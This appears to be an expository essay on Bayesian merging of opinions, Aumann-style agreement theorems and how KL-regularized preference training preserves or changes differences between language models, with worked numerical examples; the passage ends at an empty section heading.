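Learners can even know in advance that evidence will make them disagree. Suppose one learner gives a claim a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, and both regard a coin as fair and unrelated to the claim. Call it a "match" if the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or if the claim is false and the coin lands tails. Before the flip, both learners give a match a probability of 1/2. If they see heads, their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9. If they see tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1.

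These examples bear on a well-known 1979 psychology experiment in which people on both sides of the death penalty debate read the same conflicting studies and came away holding their original views more strongly. Some psychologists took this as clear evidence of irrationality. Nielsen and Stewart's argument shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the result, but it doesn't show that the participants reasoned well.

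### The Consensus-or-Polarization Law

Even endless shared evidence does not guarantee that learners will converge. Nielsen and Stewart weaken the Blackwell–Dubins theorem's assumption of absolute continuity to local absolute continuity, which applies only to finite histories and lets one learner update on anything the other might see.

Any prior $P$ is then a weighted average of two parts. One part is absolutely continuous with respect to the other learner's prior $Q$, and the other gives probability one to an event that $Q$ gives probability zero. If the first part has weight $\delta$, the learner with prior $P$ gives probability $\delta$ to merging and $1-\delta$ to the distance between the two learners rising to its maximum of 1. It therefore gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever.

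QuantEcon's example of two learners illustrates the law. The narrow learner's prior for a coin's probability of heads is uniform between 0 and 0.5, and the broad learner's is uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the broad prior's probability lies above 0.5, where the narrow prior has none, so $\delta$ is 0.5 for the broad learner, who assigns a probability of one half each to merging and polarization.

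A and B's disagreement about the answer levels off at 0.71. This doesn't break the law, because the law holds only if the evidence is also complete, meaning that the observations eventually settle every question on which the learners have opinions. Ratings never settle whether the answer is correct. The learners' opinions about the ratings themselves do merge, as the law requires.

Nielsen and Stewart conclude that guaranteed consensus depends on absolute continuity, which is not a requirement of rationality. Absolute continuity does not measure how close two learners' probabilities are. It fails if one learner gives an event a probability of one in a million and the other gives it zero, yet it can hold when they give 0.99 and 0.01. The philosopher John Earman considered the idea that shared judgments about what is impossible help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that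 this definition comes close to assuming the agreement in question.

### Learners whose hypotheses are all false

In the cases so far, at least one hypothesis has matched the ratings. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk showed that when learners give the true source of the data probability zero, their beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. But Acemoglu and colleagues note that these beliefs may never settle.

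For instance, a learner might assume that a coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, when it is in fact fair. Every head triples the odds on three quarters, and every tail divides them by three. The lead of heads over tails keeps crossing zero, so the learner becomes almost certain of one bias, then of the other, and never settles. A second learner with different prior odds on the same two biases would swing along with the first. The two would agree most of the time, and could do so confidently, even though both biases are false.

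Learners with different false assumptions can become certain of opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008), in a draft of *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, derived the condition for this. Suppose one learner is certain that raters are generous and approve of 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, while another is certain that they are harsh and approve of 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the actual approval rate is 50%, the first learner will conclude that the answer is wrong and the second that it is correct. Ten approvals in twenty ratings move their odds that the answer is correct by a factor of about 18,000 in opposite directions. Any long-run rate between roughly 31% and 69% leads them to opposite conclusions, and more ratings only make both of them more certain. Their forecasts also stay apart.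 At a rate of 50%, the first learner keeps predicting 40% approval and the second 60%.

### Is failure to merge typical?

Miller and Sanchirico's claim that priors typically fail to merge is about priors drawn at random. A prior over yes-or-no sequences can be written as a list of probabilities, one for the next outcome after each possible history. In the simplest case, every probability in both learners' lists is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The learners' next forecasts then differ by 1/3 on average after any history, so more shared evidence doesn't bring them closer. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) proves that the chance of even weak merging is zero for a much wider range of random draws.

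This depends on the distribution the priors come from. If every draw returned the same prior, the learners would agree from the start. A learner from the simplest case would also be very strange, since its forecast after 100 heads would be unrelated to its forecast after 99. Language models pretrained on overlapping collections of text are not a random sample of this kind.

Another sense of "typical" comes from topology and does not use probability. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite history can be extended so that no sequence beginning with the longer history belongs to the set. Topologists call a set meager if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meager set. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, stress that being meager is distinct from having probability zero.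 Gordon Belot used the topological sense to charge Bayesians with arrogance. As Zaffora Blando (2024) summarizes the charge in *Pride and Probability*, Bayesians are certain that they will learn the truth even when they are bound to fail on a topologically typical stream of data. Belot's argument is about learning the truth, but it also matters for agreement between learners, because a learner who never finds the truth will never agree with one who already knows it.

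Topologically typical sequences can be the wrong ones to expect. When a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads approaches one half with probability one. Yet the sequences in which this happens form a meager set, which makes them topologically atypical, because any finite history can continue with enough heads to push the share above 99% and then enough tails to push it below 1%. In a topologically typical sequence, the share swings between these extremes forever. Cisewski and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, call the topological standard self-defeating because it would require extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. They would judge learners by whether new evidence can resolve their disputes.

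Zaffora Blando found several classes of problem in which convergence to the truth is typical even in the topological sense, although every sufficiently complex class also contains problems in which it is not. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) uses another standard, under which a typical sequence obeys every statistical law that a computer could check. On such sequences, computable priors that start sufficiently close merge weakly. None of these standards describes how pretraining produces models, so none shows whether two particular models will merge.

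### Which disagreements more feedback can settle

More ratings of the same answer help when the competing explanations predict different approval rates and the learners know what those rates are, but they cannot help A and B, whose explanations predict the same ratings. Ratings of a second answer that both learners already know is correct would help. A expects 76% approval for this answer and B expects 33%, because they disagree about whether the raters are reliable. If ten of the same raters judge it and eight approve, B's probability that the raters are reliable rises from 0.22 to more than 0.99, and so does its probability that the original answer is correct.

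This matters for language models because preference training rewards answers that raters approve of, whether or not the model's beliefs about the raters are correct. If A and B were models trained this way, both would learn to give the answer with 80% approval, and the gap between their outputs on that question would close. On a new question that both could answer correctly, A would predict that users prefer the correct answer, and B would predict that they prefer an error. Whether real models generalize from feedback this way is an empirical question, but agreement on the rated questions could not rule it out.

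Ratings of answers already known to be correct or wrong can also help learners who are unsure of the approval rates, provided that raters treat these answers like any others. Each learner can then replace its guesses with the measured approval rates for correct and wrong answers. The learners who are certain that raters are generous or harsh would ignore those measurements. They need feedback that doesn't depend on raters, such as running a program to see whether it works or looking up a date. If a learner gives the truth probability zero, no feedback will help until someone changes the prior.

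## Agreement theorems and what they require

In the cases so far, the learners had different priors and saw the same evidence. Agreement theorems instead assume that two people have a common prior, meaning that they began with the same probabilities, but have seen different evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that such people can't assign different probabilities to an event if those probabilities are common knowledge between them. Two models pretrained on different documents might seem to fit this description, with the documents as their separate evidence.

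### Aumann's theorem

An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

One of Aumann's examples can be described as a guessing game. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to 4 at random, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is 1 or 4. Alice learns only whether the number is above 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other gets. If the number is 1, Alice considers 1 and 2 possible, so her probability is 1/2. Bob considers 1, 2 and 3 possible, so his is 1/3.

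Alice and Bob can each work out the other's probability before either speaks, and their probabilities still differ. Aumann's theorem allows this because the probabilities are not yet common knowledge. Bob thinks the number might be 3. If it were, Alice could not rule out 4, so she would not know whether Bob's probability was 1/3 or 1.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that if two agents share a prior and each has finitely many possible pieces of information, they will agree after finitely many steps of announcing their probabilities in turn and revising them.

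| Announcement | What becomes common knowledge |
|---|---|
| Alice: 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say this for any number |
| Bob: 1/3 | The number is not 4, or he would have said 1 |
| Alice: 1/2 | The number is not 3, or she would now have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | Nothing more, and they agree |

Alice says the same thing twice, but only her second announcement tells Bob anything.

The proof of Aumann's theorem is short. Any event that is common knowledge is made up of whole sets of possibilities that Alice cannot tell apart, such as the set of 1 and 2 in the game. If her probability is the same in each of these sets, it is also her probability given the whole event. The same is true of Bob. With a common prior, Alice and Bob have the same probability given the whole event, so their probabilities must be equal.

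Without a common prior, this last step fails. Suppose Bob had thought from the start that 1 was three times as likely as each of the other numbers, and Alice knew this. The announcements would still rule out 4 and then 3, but Bob would end at 3/4 and Alice at 1/2, and neither would have a reason to change their estimate.

Agents can agree without having used everything they know. If Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, both give a probability of 1/2 that the coins match, whatever they see. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although showing each other the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If both coins were slightly biased, for instance, each person's stated probability would reveal their toss.

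Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed examples in which two agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of steps and then suddenly agree. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a conversation between two rational agents with a common prior, unless one of them expresses complete certainty and the next opinion differs. So a transcript of two models disagreeing for several turns would not, by itself, show that they have different priors.

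### How many messages agreement needs

If agreement took longer than any real conversation, the theorem would have little practical force. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, started out expecting this and proved the opposite. Two agents with a common prior who want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1 will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1−δ, after at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

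messages. To agree within 0.25 with probability 0.75, they need at most 64 messages, and to agree within 0.1 with probability 0.9, at most 1,000. The bound is the same however much the agents know and however many states the world could be in.

Aaronson's proof tracks the average square of the agents' estimates. When Alice announces her estimate, Bob combines it with his own information. The average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two. As long as they differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². Because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

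Each agent can just say whether its estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an outsider who has heard only the conversation, although the number of messages guaranteed to be enough is then about 3,000 times larger. The result also extends to groups. If $N$ agents pass messages along a network in which any agent can reach any other in at most $d$ steps, they need on the order of $Nd^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

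The success probability comes from the agents' own prior, as in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If their shared prior is badly wrong about the world, they may actually be in one of the exceptional cases. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) therefore describes the setting as having a "common and correct prior".

Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication. Aaronson gave a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate ideal Bayesians, but its running time is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. Even if the agents only aim to agree within 0.25 with probability 0.75, that expression is about 262,000. Aaronson acknowledged that the procedure is not practical.

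### Whether deployed models meet the conditions

Deployed models don't normally announce their beliefs to one another, and a thumbs-up on one company's model doesn't reveal that model's beliefs to another company's model. The closest equivalent is training one model on another's outputs, as when Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained on answers from Qwen models. But this communication goes only one way, and the training makes those outputs more probable without requiring the model to infer what the other model must have seen to produce them.

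Aumann's agents infer how much evidence lies behind each other's announced probabilities, which isn't easy because different evidence can lead to the same probability. Someone who starts with a uniform prior on a coin's bias will announce a probability of 2/3 for heads after seeing one head, and also after seeing three heads and a tail. Ideal agents also give far more weight to each other's opinions than people do. In an example of Aaronson's, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average.

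Even a shared prior and open communication don't quite guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. The agents must have common knowledge of which prior they share. They must also have common knowledge that they all update it by conditioning, update only on truths, and know that they know whatever they know. Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions can let agents with a common prior disagree openly. Two models that started alike would therefore also need to know a good deal about each other's training.

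Whether two models have a common prior depends on how one describes pretraining. If they have the same design and training method, one could treat them as the same learner before pretraining, with a common prior and different pretraining documents as evidence. One could instead treat the finished base models as the learners, as in the account that compares the reference policy to a prior, in which case their priors differ.

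The choice of description doesn't change what the models do. Under the first description, Aumann's theorem requires the models to learn from each other what their documents implied, and user ratings contain very little of that information. The theorem does not apply under the second description. The first description is also less natural for networks that differ in size, architecture or vocabulary, because these differences are not evidence about anything.

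### Where different priors come from

Some economists and philosophers hold that rational agents must have a common prior. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aaronson describes another argument for a common prior. If two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, they may have shared a prior before they met those teachers, in which case the teachers only gave them different evidence. The same argument can be applied to earlier differences between them, eventually going back to their genes.

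Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that it can't stop there either. He imagined each agent at an earlier point, before it knew which prior it would get. At that point the agent has a "pre-prior" $q$, which covers both the facts of the world and the assignment of priors to agents. Hanson's condition, pre-rationality, is that learning the assignment should lead the agent to exactly the prior $p$ that it was assigned. For any event $E$,

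$$q(E\mid\text{the assignment of priors})=p(E).$$

Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If one of them thinks nature could just as easily have switched their priors, whatever the size of the universe, the condition requires the two priors to agree on that question. To keep a different prior, each must believe that his own would have favored a finite universe only where a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's was related to the truth only through its relation to his own. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summarized this as believing that "my prior had special origins". This belief is hard to reconcile with genetics, because the shuffling of genes between siblings doesn't depend on the size of the universe.

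Critics have objected to the condition itself. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an online essay, discusses an example from one of them, Wei Dai. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to think that later coins favor heads if the programmer's coin came up one way and tails if it came up the other. The robot knows that the coins are unrelated, so it can't satisfy the condition, although it breaks no law of probability. Dai complained that Hanson doesn't explain how such a robot should change its beliefs. The essay adds that real agents have no pre-priors, so it is unclear why a rule about pre-priors should bind them. Hanson replied that he was proposing one constraint on rationality, and that it was too much to ask for a complete account of how to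 become rational.

Developers know more about the origins of a model's tendencies than anyone knows about the origins of a person's. Some differences between models come from random initial parameters, which resemble the programmer's coin. Others come from the choice of documents, which can be connected to the truth, as when one model was trained on more of the medical literature. Hanson's argument implies that a rational model should discount the first kind of difference but not necessarily the second. However, the argument concerns what agents ought to believe, and standard preference training includes no step in which a model discounts its tendencies according to their origin.

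### Agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped the common prior and asked what agreement then requires. In this framework, $N$ agents, some of them human, must agree to within ε on each of $M$ objectives, and must succeed on all $M$ objectives together with probability at least 1−δ. With one objective, two agents and a common prior, this is Aaronson's problem.

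For fully rational agents with unlimited computing power, Nayebi showed that agreement is still possible, but the number of messages that guarantees it grows in proportion to $D$, the number of states a task can be in. Aaronson's bound did not depend on $D$. The difference arises because Nayebi's agents first have to exchange enough information to make their beliefs compatible with a common prior. A task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, and ten more facts multiply that by about a thousand. For agents with limited computing power who send noisy messages, the resources needed to reach agreement can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

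Nayebi also proved a lower bound showing that, once the number of objectives or agents is large enough, no amount of rationality or computing power can remove the overhead of reaching agreement. The published version of the work, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that people should agree on a smaller set of priorities instead of trying to encode every human value. It also warns that finite samples of a large task space will miss rare states where errors are serious, so oversight should concentrate on the parts that matter most for safety.

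These results concern agents who are trying to agree and can choose what to tell each other. Models that receive ratings from the same users have a harder task, because nobody selects the ratings to expose how the models differ. But bounds that cover every possible set of starting beliefs may be too pessimistic for models whose pretraining documents largely overlap, because those models start with much of the same information.

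### Agreement without communication

Models can also come to agree without exchanging anything, if each learns the same task well enough. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, studied pairs of models that predict a number, such as the probability that a user will approve of an answer. The two models train separately on independent samples from one distribution. The measure of disagreement is the expected squared difference between their predictions,

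$$D(f_1,f_2)=E\bigl[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2\bigr].$$

Their method compares each model with the average of the two, which nobody has to build. On a single example, let $a$ and $b$ be the two models' errors. The average prediction then has the error $(a+b)/2$, and

$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{2}-\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2=\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

The two models' errors differ by the same amount as their predictions. Over all examples, the average of the two models' mean squared losses therefore exceeds the loss of their averaged prediction by $D/4$, where $D$ is the mean squared difference between their predictions. If each model's loss is within 0.01 of the averaged prediction's loss, $D$ is at most 0.04, so the root-mean-square difference between their predictions is at most 0.2.

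Two models that disagree a lot would gain a lot from averaging, so if averaging would gain them almost nothing, they must already agree. They don't have to be accurate, because the argument works just as well when both models and their average have large losses.

Eaton and colleagues applied this to four training methods.

| Training method | Disagreement shrinks with |
|---|---|
| Stacking, which uses regression to combine separately trained models | the number of models combined |
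| Gradient boosting, which adds simple models one at a time to correct the remaining errors | the number of rounds |
| Neural network training with a search over architectures | the size of the network |
| Regression trees, which predict by a series of branching questions | the depth of the tree |

The argument applies to neural networks because one network of size $2n$ can reproduce the average of two networks of size $n$. If doubling the size would barely reduce the loss, the average can't be much better than either network, so the two must make similar predictions even if their parameters are very different. This assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The loss must also have leveled off as size increases. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.01 or more in at most 100 doublings, but 100 doublings would produce a network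 far larger than any real one. Eaton and colleagues recommend measuring the loss curve instead of relying on this worst case.

Two models trained on independent samples from one distribution have the same target and differ only by chance, so agreement is easier for them than for models pretrained on different data. Suppose instead that 80% of the relevant examples in one model's data support a claim and only 20% do in the other's. With enough data, the models will predict 0.8 and 0.2, and more data of the same kind will not bring them closer. On an even mixture of the two sources, each model has a loss of 0.34 and their average has a loss of 0.25. The gap of 0.09 is a quarter of their squared disagreement, 0.36, as the identity requires, but it is too large to satisfy the premise that averaging would gain them almost nothing.

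Pooled feedback could restore a common target for differently pretrained models. If two models learn to predict the same users' choices, and each comes within 0.01 of the loss of their averaged predictions, the limit of 0.04 applies regardless of their pretraining. This makes the result relevant to reward models. However, the limit applies to an average over the kinds of answers that users rated, so the models can still disagree widely on rare kinds.

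The result does not apply to models that choose answers to maximize reward. If users like two answers equally, a model that always gives one gets the same reward as a model that always gives the other. Averaging the two models does not increase the reward, but their output gap is 1.

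## What preference training does to a difference between starting models

When two answers earn the same reward, the KL penalty determines how a trained model chooses between them, because it penalizes every departure from the reference policy. For a given prompt, reward, reference policy and τ, exactly one distribution over answers is best. Its formula shows what preference training would do to a difference between two starting models if training reached that distribution.

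### The best distribution

For a single prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference policy's probability of answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that answer. Preference training seeks the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\tau\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find it, define a new distribution

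$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

$$\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$.

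Korbak and colleagues compare this reweighting to Bayes' rule, with $e^{r/\tau}$ as the evidence. Fan calls it a generalized Bayesian update, because $e^{r/\tau}$ replaces the likelihood but isn't the probability of any observation. In an ordinary Bayesian update, each new observation multiplies the odds again, so enough evidence can outweigh almost any prior. In preference training, more ratings make the reward estimate more accurate, but once it is accurate, the optimum stops moving. How far the reward can outweigh the starting model then depends on τ, which the developer chooses.

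Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about raters, the difference in reward between two answers is the log of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41. With τ = 1, the optimum multiplies a model's odds on A by 1.5. With τ = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58. A model that gave A 20% of the time would move to 27% with τ = 1 and to 94% with τ = 0.1, far above the 60% of raters who prefer A.

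### One reward, two starting models

Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\tau}.$$

The last factor is the same for every starting model. If one model's odds on A are 16 times another's before training, they are still 16 times as high afterward, however large the reward. This holds only if both models have the same τ and the same reward, which may not be true of two companies that fit their own reward models. Even when the ratio of the odds stays fixed, shared feedback can bring the two models' probabilities closer, depending on where they start.

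| Starting probabilities of A | Reward advantage of A | Odds on A multiplied by | Probabilities after training | Output gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 1 | 80% and 20% | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| 80% and 20% | τ | 2.7 | 92% and 40% | 0.60 → 0.51 |
| 80% and 20% | 5τ | 148 | 99.8% and 97.4% | 0.60 → 0.02 |
| 10% and 1% | 3τ | 20 | 69% and 17% | 0.09 → 0.52 |
| 10% and 1% | 7.6τ | 2,000 | 99.6% and 95.3% | 0.09 → 0.04 |

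The 10% and 1% models both start with low odds on A, but the 10% model needs much less feedback before A becomes its usual answer. The gap between their probabilities of A peaks at 0.54, when feedback has multiplied their odds by about 30, and returns to its starting value when that factor reaches 891. In general, feedback in favor of A widens the gap at first if the product of the two models' starting odds on A is below 1, and otherwise narrows it from the beginning. For the 80% and 20% models the product is 1, so feedback favoring either answer narrows the gap.

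When there are more than two possible answers, feedback can widen the gap between two models. Suppose that A and B are equally good answers and C is wrong. One model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%. The other gives A 10%, B 40% and C 50%. Their output gap is 0.3. Raters penalize C and like A and B equally, so the reward pushes C toward zero in both models and doesn't change the odds between A and B. The first model ends at 80% A and 20% B, the second ends at 20% A and 80% B, and the gap grows to 0.6. It grows because most of the overlap between the models was the wrong answer, which training removed. More feedback of this kind won't narrow the gap.

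This case may be common where a program checks answers and rewards every correct one equally. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with equal rewards, or with a small τ, the optimal distribution itself tends to concentrate on few answers. If the reference policy makes one correct solution 1,000 times as likely as another and both earn the same reward, the optimal distribution keeps that ratio. Two models that start with different most likely solutions could therefore each become repetitive while still differing from each other.

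### Resetting the reference policy

Developers can make feedback accumulate by replacing the reference policy with the newly trained model and training again. If each round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds with the same reward multiply the odds by $e^{k(r(A)-r(B))/\tau}$, as a single round would with τ divided by $k$. Five rounds with a reward advantage of τ therefore take the 80% and 20% models to 99.8% and 97.4%. Repeated training with resets resembles repeated evidence in a Bayesian update, although one model's odds remain 16 times the other's. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay the same after any number of rounds.

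ProRL periodically resets the reference policy to a recent snapshot. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the resets are meant to keep training going, because the accumulated penalty for leaving a fixed reference otherwise dominates the objective after a few hundred steps. The formula for $k$ rounds is only a guide here, because a snapshot may not be at its optimum. But it shows that two companies could start from the same model, use the same reward and τ, and end far apart. With a reward advantage of τ, a model that begins at 20% reaches 40% if its developer never resets the reference and 97.4% after five full rounds.

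### Removing the penalty

As τ approaches zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the answer or answers with the highest reward. If there is only one such answer and both models can give it, their output gap goes to zero. If several answers tie, the optimum keeps each model's original proportions among them for any positive τ. At τ = 0, every split between the tied answers is equally good, so the result depends on how training proceeds.

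Suppose the model that starts at 40% A, 10% B and 50% C has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient of the average reward, without a penalty. A's score rises faster than B's because the model gives A more often. By the time C has fallen to 1%, the odds of A against B have grown from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1. The other model comes to favor B by the same ratio, and the gap between the two models reaches about 0.93. The optimum with a small penalty would leave the gap near 0.6.

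*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes this kind of collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing the reward for an outcome by the model's current probability of producing it, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If τ is small, two models trained this way would each give A and B about half the time, whatever they preferred before, whereas ordinary preference training would leave a difference between them.

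A strong penalty can preserve the starting model's variety, but on some tasks it can also prevent the model from learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalty strengths (τ) from 0.001 to 0.3 on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. On the PantryPlan task, τ = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and a success rate within eight attempts of 82.5%. On the MathIR task, the same τ gave a success rate of only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training.

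### Sharing a reference policy

A developer can also penalize a model for moving away from several reference policies at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum then uses a weighted geometric mean of the references in place of a single one. For equally weighted references at 80% and 20%, the odds are 4 and 1/4, and their geometric mean is 1, so the combined reference is 50%. If two companies used this combined reference with the same reward and τ, they would have the same optimum whichever model each started from. In the formula, a difference between starting models persists only because each developer uses its own starting model as the reference.

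The geometric mean gives zero probability to any answer that even one reference never gives, so the trained model can keep only answers that all the references could give. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence replaces the geometric mean with an ordinary average, which includes every answer that at least one reference could give. The reversal also means that odds ratios no longer stay fixed. With separate references and a reward advantage of τ, the reversed penalty moves the 80% and 20% models to 89% and 45%, and the ratio of their odds falls from 16 to about 10.5.

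### Answers that raters never see

The formula applies to every answer a model could give, however rare. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability, the optimal policy does too. Rare answers are also not at a large disadvantage. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% takes a reward advantage of 4.6τ, and raising it from one in a million to 50% takes only three times as much.

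In online RLHF, raters judge only what the current model writes. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that sampling is usually passive, meaning that new answers come only from the model's own randomness. If the best answer has a low probability, the model may never produce it during training.

Suppose that two models answer the user who is nervous about a presentation. Both usually write lists of tips, but one writes a sympathetic paragraph 10% of the time and the other once in 100,000 replies. With τ = 0.1, if 88% of raters prefer the paragraph, its reward advantage is 20τ, and at the optimum both models would write paragraphs more than 99.9% of the time. If each model produces 1,000 pairs of replies for the raters, about 180 of the first model's pairs will contain one reply of each kind, which is plenty to learn from. The second model has a 98% chance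 of writing no paragraph at all. In that case it goes on writing lists, and the output gap grows from 0.1 to almost 1, even though both models have the same raters with the same preferences.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that such delays can be extremely long. They studied an online version of DPO that collects one new comparison per round. Even with only two possible answers, there are reference policies for which every model produced during the first

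$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\tau)}$$

rounds falls well short of the optimum, with a probability that doesn't shrink as τ does. At τ = 0.01 this is about 134,000 rounds, and at τ = 0.005 it is about 36 billion. A smaller τ makes the problem worse because the optimum can then favor an answer that the reference policy almost never gives.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures the difficulty by a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must sample from the reference policy before a good one appears by chance. For the nervous user's question, it is about 10 for the first model and 100,000 for the second.

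Developers can deliberately seek out informative answers. Xie and colleagues added an exploration bonus to DPO and proved that the number of comparisons it needs does not depend on how well the reference policy covers good answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) chose answers whose estimated rewards were uncertain and reported that this could reduce the data needed a thousandfold compared with offline RLHF. Computation is harder to reduce than the number of ratings. Foster and colleagues proved that any algorithm that reaches answers by sampling from the model must, in the worst case, draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient or with $e^{R_{\max}/\tau}$, whichever is smaller, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Exploration can bring differently pretrained models to the same good answer, but the model that started further from it may need far more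 computation to get there.

### Incomplete learning

Economists and statisticians have long studied this problem using the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose payout rates the player may not know. Suppose both players know that one lever pays half the time. An optimist's prior for the other lever's payout rate is Beta(6,4), with a mean of 0.6, and a pessimist's is Beta(4,6), with a mean of 0.4. The true rate is 80%. If each player always pulls the lever that looks better, the optimist learns the true rate, while the pessimist never tries that lever. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't guarantee that their beliefs will converge, because the pessimist never sees the optimist's data.

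Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that even a seller who cares about future profits and follows the best possible plan may stop experimenting before learning which of two prices is better. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, later gave a simpler and more general proof. The seller discounts future profits, so at some point the expected benefit of another experiment is worth less than its cost today. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) stresses that the result depends on this discounting, since an earlier proof showed that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning.

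Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, found a similar failure where the choices form a continuum, such as prices or advertising budgets, and outcomes depend linearly on them. A decision maker's false beliefs can persist under optimal experimentation however patient it is, as long as it discounts the future at all. Under their conditions, it can even know in advance that its best strategy won't reveal the truth. Outside data could change the result, which suggests that a developer might correct the same failure in models by adding comparisons between answers that other models wrote.

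Early bad luck can have the same effect as a bad prior. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) describes a player who tries each lever once and then always pulls the one with the higher average. If the better lever pays nothing on its first try and the worse one pays, the player never returns to the better lever. With payout rates of 70% and 50%, this happens 15% of the time, so two identical players can settle on different levers. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general results on such failures. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), those results show that the failures remain fairly likely even when the player starts with many samples, and also affect Bayesian players.

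A language model with a positive τ differs from these players because it never completely stops sampling any answer. It should eventually produce the rare answer and learn from the ratings, though the delay may be longer than any developer will wait. Always choosing the apparent best lever also works in some bandits. For instance, if the two payout rates add up to a known number, pulling one lever also reveals the other's rate. Preference training can benefit similarly when ratings of common answers carry information about rare ones.

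### Where the Bayesian reading fails

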